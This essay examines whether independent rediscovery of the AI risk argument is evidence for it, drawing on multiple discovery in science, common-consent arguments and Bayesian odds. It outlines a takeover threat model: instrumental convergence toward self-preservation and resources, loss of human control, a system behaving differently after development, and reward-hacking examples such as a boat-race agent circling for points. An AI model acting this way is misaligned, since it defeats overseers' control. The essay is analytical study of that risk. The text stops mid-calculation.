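# Independent rediscovery as evidence for AI risk arguments

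## What is the argument from independent rediscovery?

According to the AI risk argument, machines more capable than people may pursue goals people do not want and escape human control, with catastrophic results. Versions of this argument are older than the electronic computer. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) begins in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler warned that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage, and in 1959 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the outcome could be utopia or extermination.

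Some readers treat this record as evidence. When two scientists independently make the same discovery (the sociologist Robert Merton called these "multiples"), it is natural to think they found something real. People who separately concluded that machines could escape control may also have noticed something real. The strength of this argument depends on what exactly they agreed about.

### The AI risk argument in five claims

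1. Machines can surpass people in general ability.
2. They may do so fast, by improving themselves.
3. Their goals may not be the ones people want.
4. Most goals make survival and resources useful.
5. People could therefore lose control, with catastrophic results.

A common argument for claim (1) comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. As Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report it in *Artificial Intelligence*, evolution produced human-level intelligence, so nothing in principle prevents people from producing it artificially. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. For the later steps, it is enough that the machine is very good at things that bring power, such as designing weapons or making money on the stock market. Claim (1) does not require the machine to be conscious or intelligence to be a single quantity. It also gives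 no date, though some authors add one. For example, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, defend a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100.

Claim (2) rests on Good's observation that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that beats people at all intellectual work will therefore beat them at designing machines, and its successors can design better machines in turn. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's version needs a "proportionality thesis", which says that every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Bales and colleagues are not sure that this thesis makes sense. Writing design capacity as a constant times intelligence, C = a × I, requires levels of intelligence that can be multiplied like ordinary numbers, and we can't multiply them if we can only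 rank minds from lower to higher. Returns might also diminish, with each improvement making the next one harder to find. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists further doubts from the literature, including shortages of computing power and limits on what self-improvement can achieve.

However, the argument does not need (2). Many copies of a merely capable system might gain power by cooperating, and people might voluntarily hand power to the systems because they are useful. Refuting the intelligence explosion would show that the danger is less sudden and perhaps less probable, but it would not refute (5).

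The usual support for claim (3) is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. According to *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), a mind could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could be very skilled in this sense and care only about the digits of pi. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this conflicts with a Kantian tradition in ethics, which holds that a more rational being would also understand better what is moral and act on it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make the related objection that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be able to reflect on its goals and would not keep an arbitrary one. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity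 without reflecting on their goals in this way.

The orthogonality thesis is weaker than it looks. Bostrom explains in a footnote that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. So it removes a reason for comfort, the thought that a clever machine must be kind, without showing that anybody will build an unkind one. To find out whether anybody will, one has to look at how engineers make these systems. Bales and colleagues give two examples from reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system according to the rewards its behaviour earns. In the first, designers rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. In the second, a system that had to gather apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields, and kept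 picking them up where there were no monsters.

Claim (4) is the instrumental convergence thesis. The same means are useful for very different final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then, which gives it a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. It can have a similar reason to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as checking required no sacrifice of anything it cared about. There are exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to do nothing, which has no use for money. The "most" in (4) is shorthand for Bostrom's more careful "wide range" of goals and situations.

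Philosophers disagree about how much (4) covers. Dmitri Gallow, for example, accepts that some means are convergent but does not think the pursuit of power is one of them. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the work of such critics shows a gap in the case for (4), because nobody had yet produced a satisfactory general formalization of the claim about power.

Claim (5) combines the earlier claims. Machines that seek resources may come into conflict with people who need the same resources, and machines trying to finish a task have a reason to stop people from interfering. If the machines are also more capable, people may lose. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains, found 14 chains from 12 speakers that roughly follow this argument, from capability through unwanted goals and useful subgoals to catastrophe. Another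 6 chains, from 4 speakers, go straight from the gap in intelligence to the loss of control, without a step about the machines' goals.

### Validity, soundness and evidence

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, "All mathematicians are immortal; Turing was a mathematician; so Turing was immortal" is valid but not sound.

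Claims (1) to (4) do not entail (5), because all four could be true of machines that nobody ever releases, or that people can always switch off. A valid argument also needs the premises that people will use such machines and that the machines' attempts to gain power would succeed. Bales and colleagues support both premises by arguing that companies and governments compete, that some people will not take a warning seriously, and that a system might appear safe during development and behave differently afterwards. The dispute is then about whether the premises are true. Nobody claims to have proved them all, and Bales and colleagues advise reading the arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof. Even premises that are each plausible may be unlikely to all be true. If four premises are each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is only about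 41 percent.

Evidence is looser than validity or soundness, since it only has to make a claim more probable. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, even though a street-cleaning lorry may have passed. Agreement among thinkers, if it counts at all, counts as evidence in this sense. Having ten authors instead of one doesn't make an argument more valid or sound, but a reader who cannot check the premises, or doesn't quite trust her own check, might learn something from knowing that ten people accepted them.

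### The rediscovery argument in premises

Put as an argument, the thought runs like this:

A. Several people reached the conclusion that machines could escape human control, with catastrophic results.

B. They did not get it from one another.

C. The best explanation of A and B is that the reasoning behind the conclusion is good.

So the reasoning is probably good.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's inference from symptoms to a disease. It fails if another explanation is equally good. The idea may have spread by reading and conversation (diffusion), in which case B is false. One earlier influence, such as a popular novel, may have led several people to the same belief (a common cause). Or we may have counted only those who agreed (a selection effect).

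Premise A already raises the last of these worries. A commenter called Dmytry objected that Muehlhauser's timeline was a "cherry picked set" that left out the many qualified people who doubted the whole idea. Muehlhauser asked who had criticized it before 1993, where his timeline stops. Dmytry answered that nobody bothers to criticize an idea before it becomes popular. This is a good reply, but it creates a problem for both of them, because if early doubters had no reason to write, we cannot count them or assume that there were many.

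The people in A who feared that machines would take over may have reached that conclusion by different reasoning, and C is about the reasoning. Butler held something like (1) and (5). In the timeline, the idea of an intelligence explosion first appears in 1959, and machines with convergent instrumental goals first appear in 1977, in a novel by Thomas J. Ryan.

Muehlhauser's remarks on premise B are in tension. He introduced the timeline by describing diffusion, saying that the ideas had changed and grown as they "passed from mind to mind" over many decades. The next day another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that the post had been worth writing, since knowing who first had an idea does little to show what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that the history could reduce hero worship and help people predict "how often people independently come to conclusions about AI risk". Here he treated rediscovery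 as something whose frequency a historian might estimate, but he did not infer that the conclusions are true. Even estimating the frequency requires more than a list of names and dates, because someone has to separate the people who worked the idea out from the people who picked it up.

Missing citations do not show which group a writer belongs to. In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, Muehlhauser discusses a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the AI risk argument. The essays agree closely with earlier academic work but seldom cite it. Muehlhauser's explanation is partly that Yudkowsky prefers to work out philosophy on his own and partly that his writing style uses few citations. Only the first part of this explanation would make the agreement a rediscovery.

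Some well-known displays of agreement have little to do with B. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, signed by scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories endorsed a sentence they were shown. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander listed prestigious researchers who had raised the issue, to counter another writer's list. Such documents are evidence, possibly good evidence, of what experts believe, but they don't show how each expert came to believe it.

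If A, B and C all hold, one could still draw conclusions of different strength. The weakest is that the question deserves study. It is enough for this that thoughtful people keep arriving at the same worry, because even if they are wrong, it would be useful to know where they go wrong. A stronger conclusion is that the reasoning contains no obvious error, since one of so many people would surely have caught it. Agreement is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because people make some errors naturally and independently. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Most people conclude, without copying one another, that switching to the remaining door makes no difference, but it doubles the chance of winning from one third to two thirds.

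The strongest conclusion is that the catastrophe is likely. Rediscovery alone gives this very little support, because the likelihood depends on which goals real systems acquire and what people do about it. A person can follow the reasoning from (1) to (5) without estimating either. Writers who know the whole argument still disagree widely about the likelihood. Bales and colleagues mention pessimists who take extinction to be the default outcome, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 percent by 2070, and others who question whether the risk is even that large.

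### Three senses of "independent"

Suppose two doctors look at the same X-ray and both report a broken bone. In the simplest sense, they are independent if neither had heard the other's opinion. But both may have learned from the same faulty textbook, so a stricter sense also requires that they share no source. Even doctors who meet both conditions can agree and be wrong, because in some bones the channel of a blood vessel looks so much like a crack that almost anyone could mistake it for one.

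Conditional independence, the third sense, rules this out too. It requires that once we know whether the bone is broken, learning one doctor's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's. If T is the claim and A and B are the two verdicts, then P(A and B | T) = P(A | T) × P(B | T), and the same holds if T is false. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with AI programs that vote on an answer, shows why statisticians want conditional independence, under which each vote adds a separate amount of evidence. When votes depend on one another, a single confident error can spread through the group and look like a consensus.

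People who cite rediscovery mostly mean the first sense, which is easy to mistake for the others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that most of them did not know the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51 percent agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives to preserve themselves. They had not learned the thesis under its name, but they may have met it in a film, and in any case they read the idea in the survey. Conditional independence is even harder to establish. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suspects that instrumental convergence seems plausible because people tend to imagine that machines, like themselves, want to go on living and to own things. If he is right, people who speak different languages and have read none of the same books could all find claim (4) convincing whether or not it is true.

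## What does multiple discovery show in science?

The rediscovery argument relies on a comparison with science, where people sometimes make the same discovery independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus. Four observers discovered sunspots in 1611. In *Convergence*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) gives many more examples, from the thermometer to the typewriter.

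The scholars who first collected cases of multiple discovery wanted to know whether a discovery would have happened without the person who made it. Their evidence is much weaker on whether independent agreement is a sign of truth, although co-discoverers often do agree because they are right.

### Why scholars began to collect multiples

In an influential 1917 paper, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber described the history of inventions as "one endless chain of parallel instances", in which some people would see an inevitability that doesn't depend on the accidents of personality. Five years later, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks and compiled a list of discoveries made independently by more than one person. The list has 148 entries, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. For example, at least six men claimed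 to have thought of running a railroad on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas asked if the electric railroad wasn't inevitable once the railroad and the electric motor existed. According to *Social Change*, a 1924 analysis of Ogburn's theory, the existing culture supplies the inventor with materials and concepts, and the genius achieves what the thought of the age was going to produce anyway.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that this theory was itself a multiple. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein were among the many who had noticed that discoveries come in twos and threes and drawn the same conclusion. Merton thought it fitting that the hypothesis's own history confirmed it. But that history shows that the idea occurs easily to people, which is one thing the theory predicts, and it is evidence that discoveries are inevitable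 only if we already accept that people who separately agree tend to be right. Merton also complained that the idea had hardly developed, because each person who arrived at it stated it afresh and went no further.

In 1961 Merton had gone further, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and held that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that seem to have only one discoverer. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his findings unpublished, and other people later made them again. Merton explained the apparent exceptions by arguing that someone else would have made the discovery if the first person hadn't. One of his more plausible arguments, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, is that scientists worry about priority as if they knew that rivals were close behind. But this worry shows only that scientists expect rivals, and they may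 be wrong about how many there are. And if we count every lone discovery as a multiple that the first discoverer cut short, it is hard to say what would refute the hypothesis.

Merton wrote very little about truth. He said in 1963 that multiples "confirm the truth of the discovery", and added in a parenthesis that scientists had on occasion arrived independently at errors, but did not say how often. He was optimistic because he thought redundancy gives safety. If one scientist makes a mistake, a second who repeats the work will probably not make the same one. This is a good reason when the mistakes are accidental, but not when both scientists use the same faulty instrument.

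Merton also thought that multiples show how much scientists have in common. He argued that even those who work far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces, and that the wholly isolated scientist is an illusion. On this view, co-discoverers are like two doctors who have not heard each other's opinions but went to the same medical school. So anyone who cites Merton's multiples as examples of agreement between unconnected minds has to disagree with his interpretation of them.

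When a shared influence only directs people to a question, their agreement on the answer keeps most of its value as evidence, but there is more reason to doubt that agreement if the influence also supplies the answer. Merton's favourite case was longitude. Seventeenth-century sailors badly needed a way to find it, and this need led many astronomers to study the motion of the Moon. The need explains why they asked the same question but not the answer they reached, since the Moon would have been useless for navigation if its position had no systematic relation to longitude. Merton therefore rejected the view that social conditions determine which theories are true.

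### Could it be luck?

If the state of knowledge makes discoveries inevitable, it is odd that some have one discoverer and others have five. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a model in which the number of discoverers depends mostly on luck, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports the results of testing it in *Abstracts 1-199*.

Imagine 1,000 possible discoveries and a large number of researchers, each with a small chance of making any particular one. The Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of rare, separate events, gives the probability that exactly k people make a given discovery:

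P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here m is the average number of discoverers per discovery, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). If m is 1, the thousand possible discoveries should divide roughly as follows.

| Number of discoverers | Number of discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four | 15 |
| Five or more | 4 |

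In this imaginary science, more than a third of the possible discoveries have not been made, and a historian would have no record of them. She would find 632 discoveries, of which 264, or more than four in ten, were multiples, meaning they were made at least twice. She might well conclude from this that science was bound to make the discoveries it did.

The same reasoning applies to mathematics. *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos* (2011) treats each proof of a theorem as an arrival, like a bus at a stop, and starts counting time when researchers first conceive of the theorem. The calculation assumes that they work in isolation, which was reasonable for mathematicians on opposite sides of the Cold War, but e-mail has made it a poor assumption.

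In 1978, Simonton compared the model with the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas, and it predicted almost all the variation in how many discoverers each multiple had. He inferred that the lists probably miss many multiples, especially those with only two or three discoverers, and that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail totally, so that scientific progress is "to a large measure indeterminate". Kelly uses the same result to argue nearly the opposite, that the random pattern shows inventors are interchangeable, as we should expect if the inventions had to happen. But inventors can be interchangeable without any invention being inevitable, because chance may determine both who makes an invention and whether anyone does.

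In a second study, of 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors, Simonton found the most support for the chance theory, followed by the spirit of the age and then genius. Eminent scientists take part in more multiple discoveries (the physicist Lord Kelvin was involved in 30, according to Kelly), but this may be because they attempt more and work on problems that attract other people.

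None of this helps us tell whether an idea is true. If thousands of people each have a small chance of making a certain mistake, the number who make it will also follow a Poisson distribution, so we can't use the shape of the distribution to tell discoveries from mistakes.

Merton noticed that for most multiples we know who solved the problem but not how many others worked on it and failed. Three solutions from four attempts would suggest that any competent person could have found the answer, while three from four thousand would suggest luck, or perhaps something unusual that the three had in common. The history of the AI risk argument has the same gap, since early doubters may have had little reason to write down their doubts.

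### How common is it?

The economist Matt Clancy observes in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of multiple discoveries show only that independent discovery is possible. Learning how common it is requires a survey of ideas in general, and he reviews several attempts at one.

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. About six in ten said yes, but a career contains many projects, and only 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current one. If people are on average halfway through a project when surveyed, the risk over the whole project is about 2.5 percent.

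Structural biology provides a better count because it doesn't rely on anybody's memory. Researchers who work out the shape of a protein usually submit their model to the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that typically keeps the submission confidential until they publish. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records to see when two teams had been working on the same protein, and found that this happened for 2.9 percent of proteins. In evolutionary medicine, Painter and colleagues found that 197 of 3,488 new technical terms, or 5.6 percent, were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this is too high, since one author may have written both papers. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first. Even if every one involved true independent invention, they would amount to about 0.02 percent of successful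 applications.

Butler and Turing wrote almost ninety years apart, so the question is whether somebody who had never met the idea would eventually reach it, rather than whether two people would reach it at the same time. In Clancy's rough estimate, a project that one scientist drops has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of being completed by somebody else. The probability that nobody has completed it after twenty years is then between 54 and 67 percent (0.97^20 to 0.98^20), so most ordinary findings would probably stay lost for at least that long.

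Important findings are more likely to be rediscovered. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest, and the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10 percent instead of 2 or 3, the probability that an idea stays lost for twenty years falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that if we lost our scientific knowledge, we would recover the central ideas but not many of the minor ones.

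Wars have sometimes cut scientists off from one another, which provides a partial test. During the First World War, the share of citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the two sides' topics grew less alike each year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. On the other hand, Kelly describes how six of the seven groups trying to harness atomic energy in the Second World War separately found the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. These groups knew exactly what they were looking for, and they had all read the same nuclear physics before the research became secret. Even so, their equations differed in notation, assumptions and emphasis,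 and four of the groups treated theirs as mere theory.

Different people tend to reach the same idea independently when they can see its importance in advance. Whether machines could surpass people is an obviously important question, and anyone who has watched a machine improve can ask it. We should expect many people to have tried to answer it, and several of them to have reached any answer that comes readily to mind, even if that answer is wrong.

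### Two cases with shared influences

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace are the standard example of independent discovery. Darwin drafted his theory of natural selection in the 1840s but didn't publish it, and in 1858 Wallace, then in Southeast Asia, sent him an essay containing much the same theory. The dated drafts show that Darwin did not take the idea from the essay, and Wallace had not seen the drafts. Few claims of independence are this well supported. We usually depend on discoverers' own accounts, which Merton found unreliable on this subject. When a biography said that a scientist cared nothing for priority, he came to expect a priority dispute later in the book.

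But Darwin and Wallace both found the theory after reading Thomas Malthus, who had argued that populations tend to grow faster than their food supply. Both men got from Malthus the idea that more animals are born than can survive. The theory adds that animals with useful traits will survive more often and pass those traits on. Kelly believes that other naturalists would have reached natural selection without Malthus, which is possible but can't be tested.

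Darwin and Wallace were right even though both had drawn on Malthus, but the shared source made their agreement weaker evidence in 1858. If Malthus's premise about populations had been false, it could have misled them both, so their agreement on that premise counted as one confirmation rather than two. Their views on other points were more independent, since each had collected his own specimens and seen for himself how much members of a species vary. Biologists today accept natural selection because of a great deal of later evidence, including evidence from genetics, rather than because two Victorians thought of it.

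The discovery of energy conservation is a more complicated case. In *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), the historian Thomas Kuhn named twelve Europeans who reached all or part of the idea within a few decades. Four of them, Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludwig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz, announced it between 1842 and 1847. Kuhn identified three influences that helped lead to the idea. Experimenters had recently found many processes that turn one kind of power into another, as a battery turns chemical change into electric current. Engineers wanted to know how much work an engine could do with a given amount of fuel. And followers of *Naturphilosophie*, a speculative German philosophy of nature, believed that a single force lies behind all natural phenomena.

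The first two influences exposed people to physical evidence. Joule measured how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces, and he would not have kept getting about the same figure by different methods if energy were not conserved. The philosophy's followers, by contrast, believed in the unity of nature on general grounds and would presumably have kept believing in it whatever Joule measured. If the philosophy led someone to energy conservation without any measurement, his agreement with Joule is much weaker evidence than a second set of experiments would have been. Usually the influences were mixed. Colding, for instance, was a protégé of the physicist Hans Christian Ørsted, who was sympathetic to the philosophy, but Colding also did experiments on friction.

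Kuhn also doubted that his twelve had all discovered the same thing. Some had a general principle without numbers, and others had numbers only for heat and work. They look like co-discoverers partly because we know the finished theory and can recognise its pieces. Kelly's light bulbs raise the same problem. Historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, but the bulbs varied so much that they count as one invention only if we describe it loosely, and with a loose enough description we can find agreement almost anywhere.

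### Separate people, same mistake

Merton mentions errors in a parenthesis, but many of the famous examples turn out not to be independent. In 1846 John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier separately predicted an eighth planet from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune. In 1859 Le Verrier tried similar reasoning on Mercury, whose orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and proposed that there was unseen matter closer to the Sun. A French country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then reported that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan, and during the eclipse of 1878 two experienced American observers, James Craig Watson and Lewis Swift, each reported unknown objects near the Sun. The planet did not exist, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

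Several observers were wrong about Vulcan, but they did not reach the error independently. Lescarbault came forward after reading about Le Verrier's proposal, and Watson and Swift were searching for a planet they had heard might exist. Errors about the number of human chromosomes were not independent either. Theophilus Painter reported 48 in 1923, and for three decades other biologists who looked through their microscopes knew to expect that number and mostly agreed with it, until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46.

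The triple helix is a better example. In late 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick built a model of DNA with three chains and with the phosphate groups on the inside. Rosalind Franklin, who had taken X-ray photographs of DNA, saw that it was wrong, and they did not publish it. Early in 1953 Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, in California, published a model that also had three chains and the phosphate groups on the inside. They could not have copied a model that had never appeared in print, so they made the same mistake independently. The two teams did share a method, because Watson and Crick were deliberately imitating the model-building that Pauling had used successfully on proteins. Both teams also underestimated how much water DNA contains.

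Even correct discoverers can share an error. Kelly points out that Adams and Le Verrier calculated different orbits for Neptune, which happened to lie close together in 1846. Both men had started from an old numerical rule about the spacing of the planets, which placed Neptune much too far from the Sun. They agreed correctly on where to point the telescope, but they also roughly agreed on a distance that was wrong.

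Lists of multiple discoveries can't be used to work out whether scientists who agree independently are more often right or wrong. Ogburn and Thomas collected discoveries and inventions, which were ideas that had passed later tests or machines that had worked. Suppose scientists separately agreed on 100 conclusions, of which 60 were true and 40 false. A list of multiple discoveries would contain the 60. If they had agreed on 400 false conclusions, the list would be the same, although the share of separate agreements that were correct would have fallen from 60 percent to 13. We remember the mistaken triple helix because Watson and Crick went on to find the double helix, but most shared mistakes aren't followed by a discovery that keeps them in memory. One would have to know that the AI risk argument is correct before adding it to a list of multiple discoveries.

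## How much should agreement raise confidence?

We can't learn from a list of discoveries how often people who agree are right, but we can ask how one person should respond when she learns that others agree with her. Suppose she has studied the AI risk argument and finds it fairly convincing, then learns that five people she respects also accepted it. Should she become more confident, or had she already accounted for everything relevant when she read the argument?

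### Second-hand evidence

In his essay *Theism*, John Stuart Mill wrote that people who are not competent judges of a difficult question might do well to believe what mankind generally believes. But he thought other people's opinions should have little weight with "a thinker", because they are only second-hand evidence. They suggest there may be good reasons for the belief, and a thinker should find those reasons and weigh them. On this view, a reader who already has the reasons can ignore who accepted them.

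The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, replies that Mill underestimates what we can learn from other people's beliefs. We can use those beliefs to infer evidence we don't have. If all the neighbours have put out their recycling bins, they have probably seen a notice we missed. Mill is right that this use ends once we have read the notice ourselves. But people also misjudge evidence they do have, and the opinions of others who have looked at the same evidence are a check on our own reading of it.

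Suppose ten people work on the same mathematical problem and one of them gets 138. She should be more confident if the other nine also got 138, even though they had no information that she lacked. If the other nine all agreed on a different number, she should usually give up her own answer, even if she knows she is the best mathematician of the ten, because nine people making separate mistakes would be very unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number.

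The others may even be less well informed than she is. Kelly imagines two people estimating the proportion of black marbles in an urn, where one has watched ten draws and the other has watched six different ones. If the second person's estimate is lower, the first should lower hers a little, because the six draws are new to her. The opinion of someone like Samuel Butler helps less. He knew Victorian machines, and a reader who knows about those and about computers already has his evidence as well as her own. She can still use his opinion to check her reasoning, but it gives her no new evidence.

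People's agreement can be real evidence for a claim even when they are all wrong. Kelly considers a group in which everyone happens to make the same mistake in a calculation. Before they compare answers, none of them has a good basis for the answer, since the figures they started from entail that it is false. After they compare, each of them should be more confident of it. One might object that people can't create evidence for a claim just by believing it, but Kelly accepts the result. The group's agreement is evidence that happens to mislead them, like the testimony of an honest witness who misremembers. So agreement isn't worthless just because people have sometimes agreed on an error, as the two teams did about the triple helix, though it would be more worrying if they did so often.

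In other cases agreement is worthless as evidence. Kelly imagines that he frames the butler for a crime and plants the evidence so well that everyone else reasonably concludes the butler did it. Their agreement gives Kelly no evidence of the butler's guilt, because he knows what caused it and knows that the butler is innocent. The value of a consensus depends on the best explanation of how it came about.

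A plausible explanation of how people could have come to agree without being right weakens the support their agreement gives a belief, even before anyone has shown that the explanation is correct. Mill made a similar point. He allowed that a widely held opinion has a presumption in its favour, but thought one could rebut that presumption by finding "some other real or possible cause for its prevalence". Kelly notes that defenders of the belief can restore some of the support by finding independent reasons to doubt the rival explanation.

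### The common consent argument

The oldest argument of this form is about God. In Plato's *Laws*, the character Clinias offers as one proof of the gods' existence that all mankind, both Greeks and barbarians, believes in them. The Stoics also used the argument, and Meierding (1998) writes in *The Consensus Gentium Argument* that Cicero thought general belief in the gods settled whether they exist and left open only what they are like. Philosophers lost interest in the argument in the nineteenth century. Matheson observes in *The Common Consent Argument* that people today are more likely to meet it as an example of the bandwagon fallacy.

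In *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*, Braddock (2023) estimates that about 90 percent of people believe in a "High God", a supreme being who created or governs all of reality, and offers two arguments from this figure for God's existence. The first is that widespread belief in something is evidence for it unless we have a reason to discount the belief, and we have none here. The second is that so much agreement would be more surprising if there were no God, because history could easily have led people to other religions or to none, whereas a loving God would want people to know about him.

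Kelly thinks the best objection to the common consent argument is that most believers learned their religion from somebody else. He remarks that nobody thinks the intellectual case for Islam would be stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. The philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, his followers' agreement gives us no further evidence. Kelly thinks defenders of the argument should admit that the agreement would have been much better evidence if people had reached it separately. He thinks they should then point to isolated peoples who had similar beliefs, and to the many believers who could have abandoned what they learned as children but didn't.

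Braddock replies that there are different ways of copying. If a student copies her neighbour's answer without thinking about it, her agreement adds nothing. But if she copies it only after seeing that it makes mathematical sense and remembering that her neighbour is good at mathematics, her agreement is worth something, because she might have rejected the answer. Braddock takes this distinction between relying on a source blindly and assessing it first from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey.

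Agreement about AI risk seems to be worth something even when the argument has spread from person to person. A philosopher who first met the argument in Bostrom, tried hard to find a mistake in it and failed has checked it, even though she didn't rediscover it. Her agreement is still weaker evidence than that of someone who worked the argument out alone, because people who have already seen an answer are more likely to find it sensible and less likely to think of a different one.

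Braddock says most adult believers are like the student who checks. In one survey of about 1,000 Americans, the most common reason believers gave was the design, beauty or complexity of the world (28.6 percent), while only 7.2 percent said they were raised to believe. But people may be wrong about why they believe things, as Braddock admits, and someone who was taught about God as a child may well think as an adult that the world looks designed.

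He also argues that belief in a High God doesn't come from a common source, because research in psychology and anthropology suggests that people everywhere are naturally disposed to it. This reply is weaker because, although it may show that people didn't copy the belief from one another, a shared disposition is itself a common cause. As Kelly reports, the philosopher Hartry Field points out that if we know two people will respond to the evidence in the same way, their agreement is one piece of evidence rather than two, even if neither has influenced the other.

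Braddock can answer, as he argues elsewhere, that people would be more likely to have this disposition if God existed. But then the argument is about where the disposition came from, and the number of believers no longer matters. The same would be true of AI risk if Ben Goertzel is right that people tend to imagine machines wanting to survive. We would have to ask whether that tendency leads people to the truth about machines, however many people had followed it.

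### A worked example

So far we have only said that agreement counts for more or for less. To say how much, we can use Bayes' rule, which is simplest when we state probabilities as odds. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 means the evidence supports the claim. Meierding uses this to defend the common consent argument for God's existence. He reasons that whatever would lead people to believe in God if God didn't exist would probably also be at work if God did, so belief should be at least as common if God exists. This argument addresses only whether the evidence supports the claim, not how strongly, and it is compatible with a ratio of 1.01, which would barely raise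 confidence.

Imagine, then, that a reader gives the AI risk argument a 20 percent chance of being sound. She learns that five thinkers considered it and all five accepted it. Suppose each had a probability of 0.6 of accepting it if it is sound and 0.3 if it isn't. (All these numbers are invented.) If the five verdicts are conditionally independent, we can multiply:

- If the argument is sound, the probability that all five accept is 0.6^5 = 0.07776.
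- If it is unsound, the probability is 0.3^5 = 0.00243.

The likelihood ratio is 0.07776 / 0.00243 = 32, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 8 and the probability from 20 percent to about 89 percent. Agreement among the five thinkers has this effect even though none of them is very reliable, since each has a 30 percent chance of accepting an unsound argument.

Now add a 10 percent chance that the five had a shared source, as Darwin and Wallace had Malthus. If the source exists, it makes each of them accept the argument with probability 0.9, whether or not the argument is sound. With the source, then, the probability that all five accept is 0.9^5 = 0.59049. We combine the cases with and without it:

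- If sound: 0.9 × 0.07776 + 0.1 × 0.59049 = 0.12903.
- If unsound: 0.9 × 0.00243 + 0.1 × 0.59049 = 0.06124.

The likelihood ratio falls from 32 to about 2.1, and the reader's confidence rises only to about 35 percent. A small chance of a shared source lowers the ratio this much because five people would separately accept an unsound argument only about once in 400 times. So if the argument is unsound, a shared source is by far the most likely explanation of their agreement. Once the reader knows that all five accepted the argument, she should raise her probability of a shared source from 10 percent to 79 percent.

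If the initial chance of a shared source is 50 percent, the two probabilities are 0.334 and 0.296. Their ratio is about 1.1, so her confidence rises from 20 to 22 percent.

Finally, suppose that the source is itself more likely to exist if the argument is sound, with a probability of 0.7 against 0.3. It might be a careful book that its author would probably not have written if the argument had been bad. Then:

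- If sound: 0.3 × 0.07776 + 0.7 × 0.59049 = 0.43667.
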